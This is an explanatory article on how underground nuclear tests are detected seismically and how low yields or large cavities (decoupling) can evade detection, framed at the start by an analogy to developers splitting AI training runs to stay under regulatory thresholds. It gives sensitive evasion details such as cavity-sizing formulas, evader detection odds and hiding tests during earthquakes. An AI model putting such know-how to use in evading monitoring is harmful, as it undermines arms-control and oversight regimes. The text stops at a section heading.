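# Low-yield and cavity-decoupled nuclear tests: the limits of remote monitoring, compared with distributed AI training

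## How underground tests are detected from a distance, and why there is a threshold

Every known nuclear test since 1980 has taken place underground, and other countries detect such tests mainly from the seismic waves they send through the Earth. These waves grow with the yield, which is the energy the explosion releases. Yield is measured in kilotons (kt), and one kiloton equals the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The ground is always moving slightly, and this background motion hides the waves from a small enough explosion. A government that wanted to test in secret could therefore keep the yield very low or fire the device in a large underground cavity that weakens the waves, a method known as decoupling. Monitoring AI training raises a similar problem, because a developer could split a large job among sites or runs so that each part stays below the size at which rules apply.

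### Why testing moved underground

The early nuclear powers tested largely in the open air. In *30 years later* (2026), Xanthe Hall of the physicians' group IPPNW credits protests over the effects on health and the environment with ending that practice. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which left underground testing as the only lawful kind. Testing underground also helps a country hide what it is doing, because rock conceals the details of a test and can contain the radioactive debris, according to the National Research Council's assessment of monitoring, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

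The United States and the Soviet Union then limited the size of underground tests. A 1974 treaty limited weapon tests to 150 kt, and a 1976 treaty set the same limit for individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. An explosion of 150 kt has a seismic magnitude of about 6.1, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Seismologists had little trouble detecting events of that size, but they struggled to measure the yield accurately enough to tell whether it exceeded the limit.

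The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the UN General Assembly endorsed on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, changed the monitoring task by banning every nuclear explosion, however small. According to Daryl Kimball's speech *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. This interpretation is called the zero-yield standard.

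No seismic network can verify a total ban on nuclear tests by itself. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, pointed out eight years before the treaty existed that any network has some size of explosion below which it cannot monitor with high confidence. The study concluded that a state might still reasonably accept a ban if the benefits outweighed the harm that undetected small tests could do. On this view, how much verification is enough is partly a political judgement, and people who disagree about the value of nuclear weapons will disagree about it even when they accept the same seismology.

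### The monitoring network and the missing inspections

The treaty's verification relies on the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs from Vienna. The plan provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, 60 infrasound stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect sound in the oceans and 80 radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive material. Sixteen laboratories bring the total to 337 facilities. In February the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 of them as certified, meaning that they met its technical and operating requirements. The system had three certified stations in October 2000 and 264 in February 2011, so most of the growth came before then. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts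 on inspections* (2026) describes funding problems that threaten the monitoring effort.

All this equipment already operates, although the treaty is not in force. 44 named states must ratify it before it can take effect. When Tonga joined in 2026, the CTBTO counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, with nine of the 44 required ratifications still missing. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* lists the nine states as Russia, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, the United States, India, North Korea and Pakistan. Russia had ratified the treaty but later withdrew its ratification.

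The delay matters most for on-site inspection, in which an international team would search a suspected test area for physical evidence. Under the treaty, a member state may request an inspection based on IMS data or its own intelligence (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019), and the organisation's Executive Council must approve it. The treaty also encourages states to ask the suspected party for an explanation first. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) judges that this consultation step has had far less attention than the sensors or the inspections. The inspected area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres, or a circle about 18 km in radius. These powers do not exist until the treaty takes effect.

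For now, inspectors can only hold exercises. About 250 experts held one in Namibia with some 150 tonnes of equipment from October to November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). During the exercise, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, confirmed that real inspections would become possible only after the treaty enters into force, in an interview published as Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Until then, any judgement about a suspicious event has to rely on signals gathered at a distance.

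### From ground motion to a located event

An underground explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock, producing a compressional wave, or P-wave, in which the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. Because rock is uneven, some of the energy also becomes shear waves, or S-waves, which move the rock sideways. S-waves travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P-waves, so the time between the two arrivals shows how far away the source is. If the P-wave travels at 8 km per second, a station 800 km away records the S-wave a little over a minute after the P-wave. Other waves travel along the Earth's surface and arrive even later.

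*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the usual method for detecting a signal at a station. Software compares two running averages of the ground motion, one over a short window and the other over a much longer one. Ordinary noise raises both about equally, but a new signal raises the short-term average first. When the ratio of the short-term average to the long-term average passes a preset value, the software registers a detection. Filtering the record beforehand helps because noise and signal often differ in frequency. A lower preset value catches weaker signals but also produces more false alarms.

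Many stations improve on this by using an array, a group of sensors spread over an area from a few hundred metres to more than 40 km across. A wave from a given direction reaches the sensors at slightly different times, so analysts shift the recordings by those delays and add them together. With *n* sensors, the signal grows by a factor of *n* but unrelated noise grows only by the square root of *n*, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by the square root of *n*. Sixteen sensors give a gain of four, or 0.6 magnitude units. Kitov notes that real arrays fall short of this, partly because the signal changes shape from one sensor to the next and the shifted recordings no longer match perfectly. The delays also show which direction the wave came from.

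A good station picks up tens or even hundreds of signals a day, most of no interest, and one detection gives little information about its source. The International Data Centre, the CTBTO's processing arm, therefore looks for sets of detections at different stations that a single event could have caused. A computer tries possible places and times of origin, predicts when the waves should have arrived at each station, and adjusts its guess until the predicted and observed times match. Analysts then review the computer's list of events and add those it missed. According to Kitov, only about 60 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin were on the computer's list.

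Any estimate of the location has an area of uncertainty, because the speed of seismic waves through rock varies and nobody has fully mapped the variation. Seismologists reduce the error by calibrating their models of a region with events whose locations they already know. By 2012 the best models of Eurasia could locate small events to within about 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty would let inspectors search.

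Seismic waves that travel between about 2,500 and 9,000 km through the deep Earth lose little strength, so for decades countries could monitor each other's large tests from outside their borders. Waves recorded within about 1,600 km, called regional waves, carry higher frequencies and reveal much smaller events, but the complicated structure of the crust and upper mantle distorts them. The National Research Council found that regional recordings had improved sensitivity up to tenfold in many continental areas.

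### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Detecting an event means noticing and locating it, while identifying it means showing that it was an explosion and not an earthquake. This is a lot of work because natural events are so common. About 21 events above magnitude 4 occur worldwide each day, and lowering that cutoff by one unit raises the number roughly tenfold. Mines add more events by setting off several million tonnes of chemical explosives a year.

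In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and make strong S-waves and surface waves. An explosion puts relatively more of its energy into P-waves. To tell the two apart, analysts compare the magnitudes measured from surface waves and from P-waves for larger events recorded far away. For small events recorded nearby, they compare P-waves and S-waves at high frequencies, typically several cycles per second. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, released less than a kiloton at a site where nobody had tested before, and the ratio of P-waves to S-waves clearly distinguished it from earthquakes in the region.

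Depth and the direction of the first ground motion can also distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An event 10 km down is almost certainly an earthquake, because no tester drills that deep. An explosion's first P-wave pushes the ground up at every station, while an earthquake's pushes it up at some stations and pulls it down at others. In March 2003, a magnitude 4.3 event near China's Lop Nor test site was hard to identify with the traditional methods for distant recordings. The National Research Council reports that five techniques, including depth, first motion and the ratio of P-waves to a type of S-wave, eventually showed it was an earthquake. The council estimates that there are fewer than about one of these problem events a year.

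Identification generally needs a stronger signal than detection because it depends on a comparison. A network can detect an explosion from the P-wave alone, which arrives first and is comparatively strong, but to identify the explosion, analysts must also measure a weaker wave or show that it is missing. Suppose a P-wave is twice as large as the noise and no S-wave is visible. The S-wave could still be as large as the noise, so the analyst knows only that the ratio of P-wave to S-wave is at least about two, which may not exclude an earthquake. If the P-wave were twenty times as large as the noise, the lack of a visible S-wave would mean a ratio of at least about twenty, which is much stronger evidence against an earthquake.

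An exception to this rule arises when one or two stations are close to a small explosion. Their recordings may be enough to identify it even if a third, more distant station barely records it. Since the network needs three stations to locate an event and formally detect it, identification can then work at or below the network's detection threshold. This depends on geology. In parts of the Middle East, the crust weakens S-waves faster than P-waves, so the identification threshold stays above the detection threshold.

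The CTBTO detects and locates events and filters out those that clearly look like earthquakes, but the treaty leaves it to member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

It is hard to tell from seismic waves alone whether a small explosion was nuclear or chemical, so monitors turn to the radionuclide stations. Half of these are designed to detect radioactive xenon, an inert gas that seeps out through cracks in the rock. Detection is not guaranteed, and monitors found radioactive traces of North Korea's 2006 test but none of its larger test in 2009. Governments also have their own satellites, sampling aircraft and sensors. The United States can detect more with these than the IMS can, but secrecy limits how much of the evidence it can share.

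### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists state the size of an event as a magnitude. The one that matters here is the body-wave magnitude, written *mb*, which they calculate from the strength of the P-waves after correcting for distance and depth. The scale is logarithmic: one unit down means waves with a tenth of the amplitude. To turn a magnitude into a yield, the National Research Council use a relation of the form

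*mb* = A + B log₁₀ Y

in which Y is the yield in kilotons and A and B are constants fitted to past tests. For well-coupled explosions, meaning devices packed tightly in rock so that the waves are strong, in regions that transmit P-waves efficiently, the constants are

*mb* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

This version fits the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, Lop Nor and northern India. It gives a magnitude of 6.08 for a yield of 150 kt, close to the figure of about 6.1 for the largest tests the 1974 treaty allowed.

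Small explosions need a different slope, B. The value of 0.75 comes mostly from tests above 1 kt, and testers buried larger devices deeper to contain the debris. Greater depth weakens the waves for a given yield, so magnitude rose more slowly with yield than it would have at a constant depth, where B equals 1. A tester has little reason to bury a 10-tonne device as shallowly as the 0.75 formula implies, so the committee set B to 1 for very small events.

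| Yield | B = 0.75, efficient region | B = 1, efficient region | B = 1, Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.05 |
| 500 tonnes | 4.22 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| 10 tonnes | 2.95 | 2.45 | 2.05 |

The choice of slope, B, hardly matters at 500 tonnes, but at 10 tonnes it changes the predicted magnitude by half a unit. An event of magnitude 2.45 corresponds to 10 tonnes if B is 1, but only about 2 tonnes if B is 0.75. A slope of 1 is the cautious choice for a monitor because it gives a larger yield for a faint signal. Few tests below 1 kt are available to check either value.

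The constant A varies by region. It is 4.05 in the Nevada column, compared with 4.45 for Kazakhstan, because the Earth beneath Nevada absorbs more of the P-wave. With a slope of 1, a given magnitude therefore implies a yield about two and a half times larger in Nevada. Iran and much of Turkey resemble Nevada in this respect, while North Korea, most of Russia and large areas of China resemble Kazakhstan. The Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya has an intermediate value of 4.30.

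Once the effect of region is removed, explosions in hard rock, in salt or below the water table differ by only about 0.1 magnitude units. Water and saturated clay make the seismic waves substantially larger, and weak rock makes them smaller. The National Research Council estimates that a tester could reduce the amplitude by a factor of around three by choosing weak rock, an unusually deep hole or a region that transmits waves poorly. That is about half a magnitude unit, and would bring a 1 kt explosion in a region that transmits waves efficiently from magnitude 4.45 down to roughly 4.0. Much of this reduction is possible without a cavity. A cautious monitor should treat any yield estimated from magnitude alone as a range, and a wide one below a kiloton.

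### What a detection threshold means

A detection threshold is the size of the smallest event that a network would detect, with a stated probability (usually 90 percent), at enough stations to locate it. The IMS normally needs three stations. A network may still detect an event slightly below the threshold or miss one slightly above it. The threshold also varies with the location of the event and the set of stations, as the estimates in the 2012 assessment show.

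| Area and stations | Threshold (*mb*) | Well-coupled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world, IMS primary stations in 2007 | 3.8 | 220 to 560 tonnes |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa, same stations | 3.4 | 90 to 220 tonnes |
| Lop Nor, with stations in Kazakhstan | 2.8 | about 20 tonnes |
| Novaya Zemlya, with arrays in northern Europe | 2.0 to 2.5 | 5 to 15 tonnes |

Most of the variation in the detection threshold comes from how near and how quiet the stations are. Novaya Zemlya has few earthquakes and little mining, and four sensitive arrays in Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen monitor it. The southern oceans are among the worst places for seismic detection, though hydroacoustic stations make up for much of that. The threshold also depends on network rules. The Spitsbergen array is usually the most sensitive one for Novaya Zemlya, but it belongs to the auxiliary network, whose data the CTBTO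 adds only after primary stations have found an event. Norwegian and American seismologists who use the array's data continuously can detect smaller events at Novaya Zemlya than the IMS bulletin would list.

The threshold at one place also changes from hour to hour. Norwegian seismologists tracked it for Novaya Zemlya throughout 9 February 1998. It stayed near magnitude 1.8 most of the time, but rose to 3.1 for about ten minutes while waves from an earthquake in the Sea of Okhotsk, on the far side of Russia, passed through the arrays. On the small-event slope, that rise corresponds to a twentyfold increase in the threshold yield. A tester might be able to hide a larger explosion during such an interval, but large earthquakes come without warning, so the device would have to be kept ready to fire.

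The threshold also depends on the confidence required. A monitor needs to know the yield above which a test will almost certainly be detected, while an evader needs to know the yield below which it will almost certainly go undetected. The National Research Council calculates that lowering the chance of detection from 90 to 10 percent reduces the threshold yield by a factor of about 2.5. An evader would then have to limit a well-coupled test at Novaya Zemlya to 2 to 6 tonnes. Neither side can be confident of the outcome for yields between the 10 and 90 percent thresholds.

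Public statements usually reduce all this to one number. When asked about two very small events near Lop Nor in June 2020, the CTBTO said that the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more. In a region like Nevada, 500 tonnes corresponds to magnitude 3.75, almost exactly the worldwide threshold of 3.8. The 500-tonne figure looks like a cautious estimate for the whole globe. If so, the IMS should be able to detect smaller explosions in Europe and much of Asia.

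Some evidence suggests that it does not do much better. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events that the International Data Centre listed between 2003 and 2025 in a broad area around Lop Nor. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion, so the number of events in a complete list should rise at a steady rate as magnitude falls. In this area, the list contains fewer events than expected below about magnitude 4.0, so the centre's standard methods miss many real events below that magnitude. The 2012 map estimated that the stations could detect events in Asia down to magnitude 3.4 with 90 percent probability. The difference of 0.6 units amounts to a factor of four in yield. Kitov read the 4.0 figure only roughly from a graph, but his count is the more direct evidence on whether a small event near Lop Nor would have been listed, because it shows what reached the bulletin over two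 decades. The threshold of 2.8 for the site, by contrast, describes what specialists can find when they examine recordings from nearby stations.

### Comparison with recordings of earlier events

Specialists can lower the threshold where they have good recordings of earlier events, using a method called waveform cross-correlation. Waves from two events at nearly the same spot take nearly the same path to a given station, so the layers and irregularities along the way shape both signals in the same way. The second recording then resembles the first, even if it is far smaller. Comparing short-term and long-term averages doesn't use this resemblance, because those averages measure only how much energy arrives, not the shape of the signal.

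To exploit the resemblance, an analyst takes the recording of a known event as a template and slides it along the continuous record from the same station. At each position a computer multiplies the two traces point by point, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of both traces:

C = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

Here *x* is the template, *y* is the stretch of record under it, and C lies between −1 and 1. Random noise gives products that are positive as often as negative, so their sum stays close to zero. A weak copy of the template gives products that are mostly positive, so C rises. The division removes the effect of size, so a small event can match a large one as well as another large event would, as long as noise does not swamp it. Kitov reports that the technique can find a signal with a tenth of the amplitude of artificial random noise.

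Real noise consists partly of other seismic signals, which may resemble the template, and the method works poorly after a large earthquake, when similar aftershocks fill the record. Kitov nevertheless estimates that it typically lowers the detection threshold by a factor of ten. If this held in amplitude for small explosions near a known site, it would lower a limit of 500 tonnes to about 50. In trials with IMS data, experienced analysts checked the events that cross-correlation had proposed and confirmed enough of them to enlarge the official bulletin by 50 to 70 percent. They had to check because such a sensitive detector produces many false alarms. In his own processing, Kitov allowed each station one detection a minute and relied on agreement between stations to discard chance matches.

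The method works well at former test sites. Modern stations recorded several of China's last explosions at Lop Nor in the 1990s, and North Korea's tests served as templates for one another. The signals from North Korea's 2009 test looked like those from 2006 scaled up by a factor of four to six. The close match allowed researchers to place the two explosions within about two and a half kilometres of each other, far more precisely than they could determine the absolute location of either one.

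This dependence on earlier recordings also limits cross-correlation elsewhere. The template event and the new event must lie within several kilometres of each other for recordings made at regional distances, and within some tens of kilometres for those made at great distances. If a tester moved to ground with no recorded explosions, analysts would have to use earthquakes or mine blasts as templates, if any had occurred close enough, and an explosion's signal resembles an earthquake's less than it resembles another explosion's.

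## How a large cavity muffles an explosion

In a decoupled test, a large cavity changes how the explosion affects the nearest rock, so the seismic waves start out weaker than in an ordinary coupled test.

### What a coupled explosion does to rock

*Enhanced Coupling and Decoupling of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Terhune, Snell and Rodean, 1979) describes how the damage to the rock changes with distance from the explosion. The device releases its energy in a very small space and drives a shock wave into the rock at a pressure of around 10 million atmospheres. The shock vaporises the nearest rock. Farther out it melts the rock, then crushes it, and finally only cracks it. The shock weakens because it spreads over an ever larger sphere and loses energy by damaging the rock. Once the pressure has dropped to about 100 atmospheres or less, the rock springs back almost completely after the shock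 passes. Physicists call this an elastic response, and the distance at which it begins is the elastic radius.

Distant stations record only the waves that leave the elastic radius. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Seismic Characteristics of Cavity Decoupled Nuclear and Chemical Explosions*, Murphy and Barker (1995) give the strength of the source at low frequencies as

S ∝ P r³

where P is the pressure at the edge of the elastic region and *r* is the elastic radius. At a given depth P depends mainly on the type of rock, so the strength of the waves depends on how far the damage extends. Crushing does use up energy, but the crushed rock still passes the push outwards, and that push ends up acting on a very large sphere of intact rock.

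Another measure of the source is the volume of rock that the explosion permanently pushes outwards. A cavity muffles an explosion by making this volume much smaller. Heusinkveld (1981), in *Calculations on Seismic Coupling of Underground Explosions in Salt*, adjusted a computer model until it matched the ground motion from a coupled 5.3 kt test in Mississippi. The results imply that a coupled 1 kt explosion in salt permanently moves about 6,300 cubic metres of rock outwards across any sphere drawn around the damaged zone.

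### Latter's theory and the limit on wall pressure

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, developed the idea of decoupling in 1959. He proposed a cavity so large that the explosion would not damage the rock. The shock must cross the air in the cavity before it reaches the wall, and strong shocks fade faster in air than in rock. According to Murphy and Barker, shock pressure falls with the cube of distance in air but with the square in rock, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth in air and a quarter in rock. The shock therefore weakens within a shorter distance to a level the rock can withstand, and the elastic region begins at the cavity wall.

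Most of the energy stays in the cavity as hot, compressed gas. After the shock has bounced back and forth and died away, the gas presses evenly on the wall with a pressure of

P = (γ − 1) W / V

where W is the energy released, V is the volume of the cavity and γ is a number that relates a gas's pressure to its energy. It is 1.4 for cold air. Lamb (1960), in *Some Seismic Effects of Underground Explosions in Cavities*, used 1.2 for the hot gas after an explosion.

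Lamb also explains why the weight of the overlying rock matters. Rock can bear a great deal of squeezing but very little stretching. Gas pressure inside a cavity stretches the wall, much as air stretches a balloon, and cracks open if the stretching wins. The overlying rock squeezes the wall and holds the cracks shut. Its weight per unit area, called the overburden pressure, equals ρgh, where ρ is the density of the rock, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the depth. The Latter criterion limits the gas pressure to half of this:

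P ≤ ½ ρgh

The margin is there partly because the pressure on the wall briefly rises far above its final, steady value when the shock first reflects. In *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, Latter (1960) chose a cavity volume meant to keep the rock elastic even during this reflection.

The criterion is a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee an undamaged wall. Digging a cavity disturbs the stresses in the rock, so the compression along the wall varies from place to place. Lamb calculated that at the top and bottom of a spherical cavity it could be as little as 0.11 to 0.38 of the overburden pressure, depending on the properties of the rock. Gas at Latter's limit would add tension equal to a quarter of the overburden pressure, enough to open cracks where the compression is at the low end of that range. Lamb found other plausible conditions in which the compression disappeared, and advised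 extreme care in measuring the stresses at any proposed site.

The earliest design was more elaborate than an air-filled hole. In March 1959, a panel of American scientists that was led by Lloyd Berkner and included Latter reported to the White House. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* proposed filling the cavity with hydrogen, or thinning the air to a hundredth of its normal density, so that the energy would reach the wall as radiation rather than as a shock. The wall would then face a temperature of roughly 100,000 degrees, and material flying off it could give the rock an extra push. The panel thought this effect was probably small and suggested putting thin foils inside the cavity if it was not. It was more worried about cracks in the rock, and admitted that it was "entirely ignorant" of how common they were.

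### How large the cavity has to be

Latter's criterion and the gas-pressure formula together give the smallest volume that will do:

V = 2 (γ − 1) W / (ρgh)

The required cavity volume is proportional to the yield, W, because twice the energy needs twice the space to produce the same pressure. It is inversely proportional to the depth, h, because deeper rock can hold back a higher pressure. The radius of a spherical cavity therefore grows as the cube root of W/h. At a fixed depth, ten times the yield needs ten times the volume but only 2.15 times the radius.

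The size of cavity needed to muffle an explosion depends strongly on depth near the surface. The best-known decoupled test, Sterling, took place in 1966 at a depth of 828 m. By Murphy and Barker's scaling, a 1 kt explosion at that depth would need a cavity about 23.5 m in radius to be decoupled as well as Sterling was. At 161 m, it would need a cavity about 40 m in radius, with five times the volume.

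The standard example is a 1 kt explosion in salt at a depth of 1 km, in a cavity with a radius of 25 m and a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. One kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so with γ at 1.2 the gas settles at about 12.8 million pascals, or 126 atmospheres. Salt weighs about 2.2 tonnes per cubic metre, which gives an overburden pressure of 213 atmospheres at 1 km and a limit of half that, 106. By this calculation the cavity is slightly too small, and strictly meeting the criterion would require a radius of 26.5 m. The National Research Council, scaling from the Sterling data, puts the gas pressure at about 100 atmospheres, just inside the limit. The uncertainty in γ alone could account for the difference.

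Other published cavity sizes for 1 kt vary more widely. Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, takes his from the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study. Terhune and colleagues quote theirs from earlier calculations by D. W. Patterson.

| Source | Conditions | Radius for 1 kt | Volume (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkner's panel | Gas pressure held to 50 atmospheres | 33 m | 150,000 |
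| Latter | Salt, about 1 km deep | 26 m | 70,000 |
| Terhune and colleagues | Salt | 30 m | 113,000 |
| Terhune and colleagues | Granite | 20 m | 34,000 |
| Leith | Salt, 828 m deep | 25 m | 65,000 |
| Leith | Granite, 828 m deep | 20 m | 34,000 |

The panel's cavity is so large because its members did not know how much pressure rock could withstand and assumed a low limit. The gap between 20 and 25 m matters more today because it nearly doubles the volume to be excavated. The smaller figure assumes that granite can take a higher pressure than salt because it is stronger. Leith noted that the granite radius might be poorly determined, and the National Research Council cites later work by Murphy that found nearly the same radius for both rocks. If that is right, a 20 m granite cavity dug for 1 kt would fully decouple only about half a kiloton.

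### Cavities that are larger or smaller than necessary

Once the wall responds elastically, making the cavity larger does not weaken the low-frequency waves any further, a result Berkner's panel derived in 1959. Doubling the radius cuts the gas pressure to an eighth, but it also gives the wall four times the area and makes it move twice as far under a given pressure. These changes cancel exactly, so the explosion pushes the same volume of rock outwards.

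According to the theory of elasticity, the wall of a spherical cavity moves outwards by Pr/4μ, where μ is the rigidity of the rock. With Heusinkveld's value for salt, 13.9 billion pascals, the wall in the 1 kt example moves by about 6 mm. That displaces some 45 cubic metres of rock, compared with 6,300 for the coupled explosion, so the waves are about 140 times weaker. Some waves remain however large the cavity is, because the gas always pushes the wall outwards by some amount.

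Real salt may muffle an explosion less than this. Sterling, the only nuclear test close to full decoupling, reduced the seismic waves by a factor of about 70, and researchers disagree about why the factor was not higher. Murphy and Barker thought that Sterling's cavity was somewhat too small, and cited computer simulations that reproduced the Sterling result and gave factors of 100 to 200 for much larger cavities. Denny and Goodman (1990), in *A case study of the seismic source function*, re-examined the data and found that the cavity had not been badly overloaded. According to the National Research Council, they concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor much above 70.

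The simulations depend heavily on the strength of the salt, which is hard to know. To match the coupled Mississippi test, Heusinkveld had to assume that the salt was only a quarter as strong as laboratory samples. For Sterling, the calculated factor was 108 with that strength and 65 with half that strength. A tester relying on such a calculation could be wrong by nearly a factor of two even if the physics were correct. Murphy and Barker used 70 in their estimates, following the one measurement.

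If the yield is too large for the cavity, the pressure damages the wall and the elastic region begins farther out, as it does in a coupled explosion. The decoupling is then only partial, and seismologists call the explosion overdriven. Before anyone had tested this, some researchers suspected that decoupling would fail completely as soon as the rock passed its elastic limit. Latter concluded from the Cowboy experiments, which used chemical explosives in salt, that the decoupling factor falls only gradually. The National Research Council, however, judges from later nuclear data that the factor drops steeply once the gas pressure exceeds the overburden pressure, which is twice Latter's limit.

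This is hard to settle with theory, because the theory has to describe rock as it breaks. *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, by Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), found that permanent deformation of the rock has no effect in a full-sized cavity. In an overdriven cavity, the effect depends on the depth, the degree of overloading and how the rock behaves in detail. *A static theory of the seismic coupling of a contained underground explosion* (1961) matched the Cowboy results reasonably well, but only by adjusting the friction within the broken rock to below the values usually measured in loose material. A model fitted this way is weak evidence about a different rock or a much larger yield.

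A very small cavity can strengthen the seismic waves from an explosion, making the test easier to detect. Terhune and colleagues calculated the waves from a 1 kt explosion in granite for cavities of increasing size, and found that they were strongest at a radius of about 2 m. In a cavity of that size, the explosion doesn't use energy to vaporise rock, which leaves more for the waves. The cavity also changes the speed and duration of the outgoing pulse in a way that strengthens the waves. The available data from Nevada tests could neither confirm nor rule out this effect.

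### Elongated cavities

Latter's theory assumes a spherical cavity, but long, narrow cavities are easier to dig in hard rock. This is because the stability of an underground opening depends mostly on its shortest dimension. A cylinder 16 m across and 320 m long has about the same volume as a sphere 50 m across.

In theory, the cavity's shape should matter little at low frequencies. A wave of one cycle per second in salt is more than 4 km long, far longer than the cavity, so a distant station records only the combined push from the whole wall. The gas pressure depends only on the cavity's volume. Leith reviews computer simulations that support this argument. In one set, cavities four times as long as they were wide decoupled explosions effectively. In another, even cylinders 20 times as long as they were wide kept most of the effect. Murphy, Kitov and colleagues (1996), in *Further Studies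 of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities*, reached the same conclusion from small Soviet chemical explosions in a limestone chamber at least six times as long as it was wide.

The agreement covers only low frequencies. In an elongated cavity, the first shock hits the nearest parts of the wall much harder than it would in a sphere of equal volume, and can damage the rock there. The uneven push also moves rock sideways as well as outwards, which produces S-waves. Leith noted continuing debate about these S-waves and about the high-frequency waves from elongated cavities. He assumed full decoupling only up to an aspect ratio of 8 to 1.

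### Why the factor shrinks at high frequencies

A single decoupling factor describes only the low-frequency waves. Any explosion sends out waves of roughly equal strength up to a corner frequency, and increasingly weak waves above it. The corner frequency is inversely proportional to the elastic radius. A cavity reduces that radius, which raises the corner frequency, so the waves from a decoupled explosion are weaker overall but start to fall off at a higher frequency.

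Murphy and Barker calculated the coupled and decoupled sources for a 10 kt explosion 1 km deep in salt. The National Research Council gives the corner frequencies as 2 cycles per second (Hz) for the coupled explosion and 12.5 Hz for the decoupled one. Between these values, the coupled signal weakens as frequency rises while the decoupled one does not, so the decoupling factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 near 10 Hz. Smaller explosions have higher corner frequencies, so for 1 kt the factor drops at higher frequencies, to about 30 at 15 Hz and 10 at 25 Hz.

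These numbers are not fully consistent. Murphy and Barker describe source strength as falling with the square of frequency above the corner. If that fall started at 2 Hz, the factor would drop to about 3 by 10 Hz, well below 15. The higher figure is the more cautious one for a monitor because it assumes more muffling. By either figure, a cavity hides much less at 10 Hz than at 1 Hz.

The simple model also leaves out the shock bouncing around inside the cavity. When Murphy and Barker simulated the shock in detail, the explosion produced more high-frequency waves than the steady-pressure model predicts. The difference extended to low frequencies because the first pressure spike also damaged some of the rock. They warned against applying the simple model to yields and cavity sizes far from those already tested. Within that range, it works well. They used it to predict the recording of the coupled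 test at the same site from a recording of Sterling made 16 km away, and the prediction closely matched the actual recording.

A cavity muffles waves best below 1 Hz, so stations near the explosion have an advantage because they can record higher frequencies, which the Earth absorbs over long distances. Berkner's panel assumed that stations more than 2,000 km away could easily receive only waves below 1 Hz. For a denser network, with stations 170 km apart and recording at about 10 Hz, the panel halved the factor by which it predicted a cavity would muffle a 1 kt explosion, from 700 to 350. Modern regional stations often record frequencies up to 20 Hz in areas that transmit waves efficiently.

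A nearby station may be able to detect a decoupled explosion without using high frequencies. The National Research Council notes that a 1 kt explosion decoupled by a factor of 70 produces low-frequency waves like those of a coupled explosion of about 15 tonnes, which good regional networks can already detect.

### Why the early predictions differ

The first estimates of the decoupling factor ranged from 100 to 700. Much of the spread comes from which explosions were compared. The factor is a ratio between a coupled explosion and one in a cavity, and the two need not be in the same rock. Several early estimates used Rainier, a coupled 1.7 kt test in Nevada, as the reference. Rainier was in tuff, a rock made of compacted volcanic ash.

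| Estimate | Coupled explosion in | Cavity in | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkner's panel, 1959 | Tuff | Hard rock | 700 |
| RAND calculation, 1959 | Tuff | Salt or hard rock | 300 |
| Predictions for the Cowboy experiments | Salt | Salt | 100 to 130 |
| Latter's result from Cowboy, 1960 | Salt | Salt | 120 |

The lower end of the range predicted for Cowboy comes from *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities*, an early report on the experiments. Latter saw no conflict between the reduction factors of 300 and 120. If a coupled explosion in tuff makes waves two or three times as strong as one in salt, the same cavity could have a factor of 300 relative to tuff and 120 relative to salt. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* (1961) gives the same explanation, with a salt-to-salt factor of 100. On this reasoning, a tester could make the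 waves two or three times weaker by choosing salt over tuff, even without a cavity.

Latter inferred that difference between the rocks from the gap between the two factors, but Murphy and Barker's later figures give it little support. His explanation requires a coupled explosion in tuff to make stronger waves than one in salt. Murphy and Barker put explosions in dry, porous tuff 0.75 magnitude units below those in hard rock, though wetter tuff would transmit more. The figure of 300 was based on ground motion measured around Rainier and may have been too high.

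A comparison within the same rock is more useful for monitoring, because the formulas that relate magnitude to yield describe well-coupled explosions. The logarithm of the decoupling factor then gives the drop in magnitude, so a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or 1.85 units. Murphy and Barker therefore expect a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion to have a magnitude of about 2.6 in a region that transmits seismic waves efficiently and 2.2 in one like Nevada. For 10 kt, they expect 3.35 and 2.95. They also estimate that about 7 tons of chemical explosive, packed tightly in rock, would shake the ground as much as the decoupled 1 kt explosion.

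## What the decoupling experiments found

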